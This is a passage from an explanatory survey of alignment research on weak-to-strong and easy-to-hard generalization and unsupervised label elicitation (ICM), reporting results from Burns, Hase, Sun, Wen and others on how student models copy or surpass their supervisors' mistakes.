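The student's success depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues created sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. When they reversed labels at random, the errors had no pattern to learn, so the student could become much more accurate than its labels. The student learned the errors much faster when they instead reversed the labels of the longest examples.

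They also made the supervisor's verdict trivial for the student to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence method, which had worked best on language tasks, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But pretraining gives a larger model much more practice at predicting human mistakes than small models' mistakes, because it includes a vast amount of text by people who make them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could make their results too optimistic.

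Raters' preferences for length, confidence and agreement look like errors that a student model can easily copy. Reward models certainly learn readily to favour length. If a rater's mistakes follow a simple rule, more labels help the student learn that rule, and a student that fits the labels perfectly has a PGR of zero.

Stopping training early can help, because students sometimes improve before they start copying their supervisors' errors. Using correct answers to choose the best stopping point raised the PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 points on language tasks, but a developer without those answers can't do this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes from theory that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels, and that the supervisor needs to be accurate and have well-calibrated confidence.

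### How far easy examples go

Training only on easy examples avoids many of these mistakes, since people can label them reliably. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much this loses compared with training on hard examples. Their measure resembles PGR but uses a model without any task examples as the baseline:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

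All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

The researchers tested this on science questions, general knowledge and school mathematics, and defined difficulty in several ways, including grade level and number of reasoning steps. Easy examples usually recovered 70–100% of the gap. In one test, they asked Llama 2 college-level science questions with ten examples in the prompt. Eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%, so the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew.

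Easy examples can be the better choice for training even when hard ones are available. If hard examples cost twice as much to label, spending the same budget on easy ones gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. In a test on science questions where some labels were deliberately wrong, easy examples also did better when at least 10% of their labels were wrong and the error rate for hard examples was twice as high. Raters may well make that many mistakes on hard answers, since the specialists who checked research reports accepted at least 28% of the planted false claims.

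A model can't learn college physics from ten third-grade questions, so it must be using knowledge it already has. Hase and colleagues explain the result the same way. The result is encouraging for tasks where the model knows more than its raters, but it gives little reason to expect the same where the model also lacks the knowledge. The questions also had short answers, so the study doesn't show whether labels on short answers would teach a model to judge a long report.

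Burns and colleagues found less encouraging results in chess. Models trained only on easy puzzles improved on average across all puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as the same model without this training, or slightly worse. Hard puzzles may require calculation that a model can't learn from easy ones.

### A reward model for harder problems

Judging a solution is often easier than producing one, so a reward model might generalize to hard problems better than a policy does. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained policies and reward models on solutions to problems at levels 1–3, then used the reward models to score solutions at levels 4 and 5. Some of the reward models scored each step of a solution as well as its final answer.

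The reward models were useful for choosing among solutions that a policy had written. Sun and colleagues had the policy solve each problem many times and gave more weight to the answers whose solutions scored well. This consistently beat a majority vote, and by a larger margin on the harder problems. In a similar test on programming, a 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with one attempt, and 10.7% when a reward model trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 attempts.

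Scoring individual steps probably helps because a hard solution can consist of steps that also occur in easy ones. But a reward model trained only on easy solutions may score a new method incorrectly, or give a high score to plausible steps that don't answer the question.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. The test set contained 500 problems, and the reported accuracies imply that 262 were hard. The table shows how many of those hard problems the 7-billion-parameter policies solved, calculated from the reported results.

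| Reinforcement learning | Hard problems solved, with human step labels | Hard problems solved, with automatic step labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 39 |
| On easy problems, with known answers | 37 | 40 |
| On all problems, with the reward model scoring the hard ones | 39 | 42 |

Adding the hard problems to training gave two more correct solutions in each case, which could easily be due to chance. With another training algorithm, adding them reduced the number solved from 42 to 28. The best policies scored 34.0% on the whole test set, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all difficulty levels. But most of the improvement from reinforcement learning was on easy problems, so that comparison is poor evidence that training with the reward model made policies better at solving harder ones.

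### Labels chosen for mutual consistency

If the model can already judge an answer, it may not need human labels at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM).

ICM searches for labels that predict one another and don't contradict one another. It scores a set of labels by

α × Σᵢ log P(label i | example i, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

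P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to a label after seeing the others, and α sets how much this counts relative to contradictions. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem, for example, can't both be correct. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the existing labels.
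3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only sometimes, and less often as the search continues.

The search can return to earlier examples, so it can correct bad initial labels. The model then trains on the final set.

Suppose the model must label two statements, that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Labelling both true is consistent and reflects one idea of harmlessness. Labelling both false is equally consistent, but it scores lower because the pretrained model assigns those labels a lower probability. Consistency alone doesn't determine the right labels, so the method depends on the model already having a good idea of harmlessness.

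| Task | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with human labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

People were right only 60% of the time on the last task, so ICM can draw out an ability that human labels would have missed. The comparison with human labels in the third row is harder to interpret, because each training label came from one person, while the test labels were the majority vote of four. ICM may have done better partly because it avoided individual raters' random mistakes. The test also measures agreement with people, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake that most of them shared.

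Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a chat assistant against that reward model. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus, not from people, so the two assistants could differ in ways that model did not detect.

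ICM did less well when the reward models themselves were compared. With 5,000 examples each, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. On two difficult sets of comparisons, the model trained on human labels reached 66% accuracy, while most of the others were close to chance. ICM did better than human labels when only 512 of those labels were available. Good human labels were therefore still useful, especially for tasks with clear right answers.

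ICM fails when nothing leads the model to the standard that people want. Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems and always preferred the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. A developer's own rules about tone or risk could cause the same problem, though the developer could describe them in the prompt. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still need to write such principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

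### When another pattern is easier to find than truth

A model may also find a consistent set of labels that tracks something other than truth, such as what people believe or an answer's political leaning. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests methods on examples where such patterns are more prominent than truth. It also tests them on training sets in which nearly all the examples are correct, and on tasks that the model can't do but may still answer confidently.

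All the existing methods in that study did significantly worse under these conditions, including methods that learn from easy labels. ICM's success on common misconceptions shows that a method can find the true answer when popular belief is wrong, but a developer can't assume that it will. The study also explores combining several unsupervised predictors and adding easy labels to unsupervised methods. Easy labels could rule out a political pattern that fits them badly, but not "what raters believe" if the raters were right about every easy example.

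*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that favouring coherent answers, meaning those the pretrained model can describe briefly, reduces the risk of overfitting a limited set of labels. By this argument, a pretrained model is the best available guide, but a common mistake in its training text could also have a brief description.

Other researchers try to identify which weak labels are worth using:

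- *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasises finding out whether the student already knows the answer before relying on a weak label.
- *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) lets the student decide how much weight to give each of several supervisors. It usually gave the most weight to the best one, without information about their accuracy.
- *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the more useful labels from a noisy set to train reward models that score steps in biological reasoning.
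- *Trust Functions* (2026) treats learning when to trust the supervisor as the central problem. It cites evidence that confidently wrong labels are especially harmful when the new examples differ from the training data.

Keeping only the labels that the supervisor is sure of isn't enough. Burns and colleagues found that this helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70–80%. With human raters, it could also keep the most harmful mistakes. If nearly everyone prefers a polished wrong answer, a filter based on confidence or agreement will keep that label.

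### Why known answers may flatter the results

Researchers can measure whether a method works on hard tasks only if they know the answers. But if people already know an answer, it may appear in the model's pretraining text. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule this out for their test questions. The photograph experiment partly avoids this problem because the student's pretraining included no image labels, and the student still recovered 42% of the gap. That supports the idea that a student can become more accurate than its supervisor, though recognising objects is very different from judging a research plan.

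Known answers can also influence training. Sun and colleagues saved several versions of each policy and chose the one with the highest accuracy on a separate set of problems that included hard ones. The answers to hard problems therefore helped determine the final policy, even though the policies learned only from solutions to easy problems. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks to reduce the risk of tuning the methods to the test data.

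A more realistic experiment would use real raters on a task that experts can judge with enough time. Developers could train one reward model on quick, unaided ratings and another on carefully corrected ones, then test both against new expert judgements. The claims from research reports would suit this experiment because specialists labelled them unaided, then corrected many of those labels with an AI agent's help. If the first reward model repeated the specialists' original mistakes, it would have learned to predict its raters' labels, mistakes included. If it avoided most of them, developers would have better evidence for using the method on somewhat harder reports, though the decline from eighth-grade to third-grade examples is a reason not to extrapolate far.
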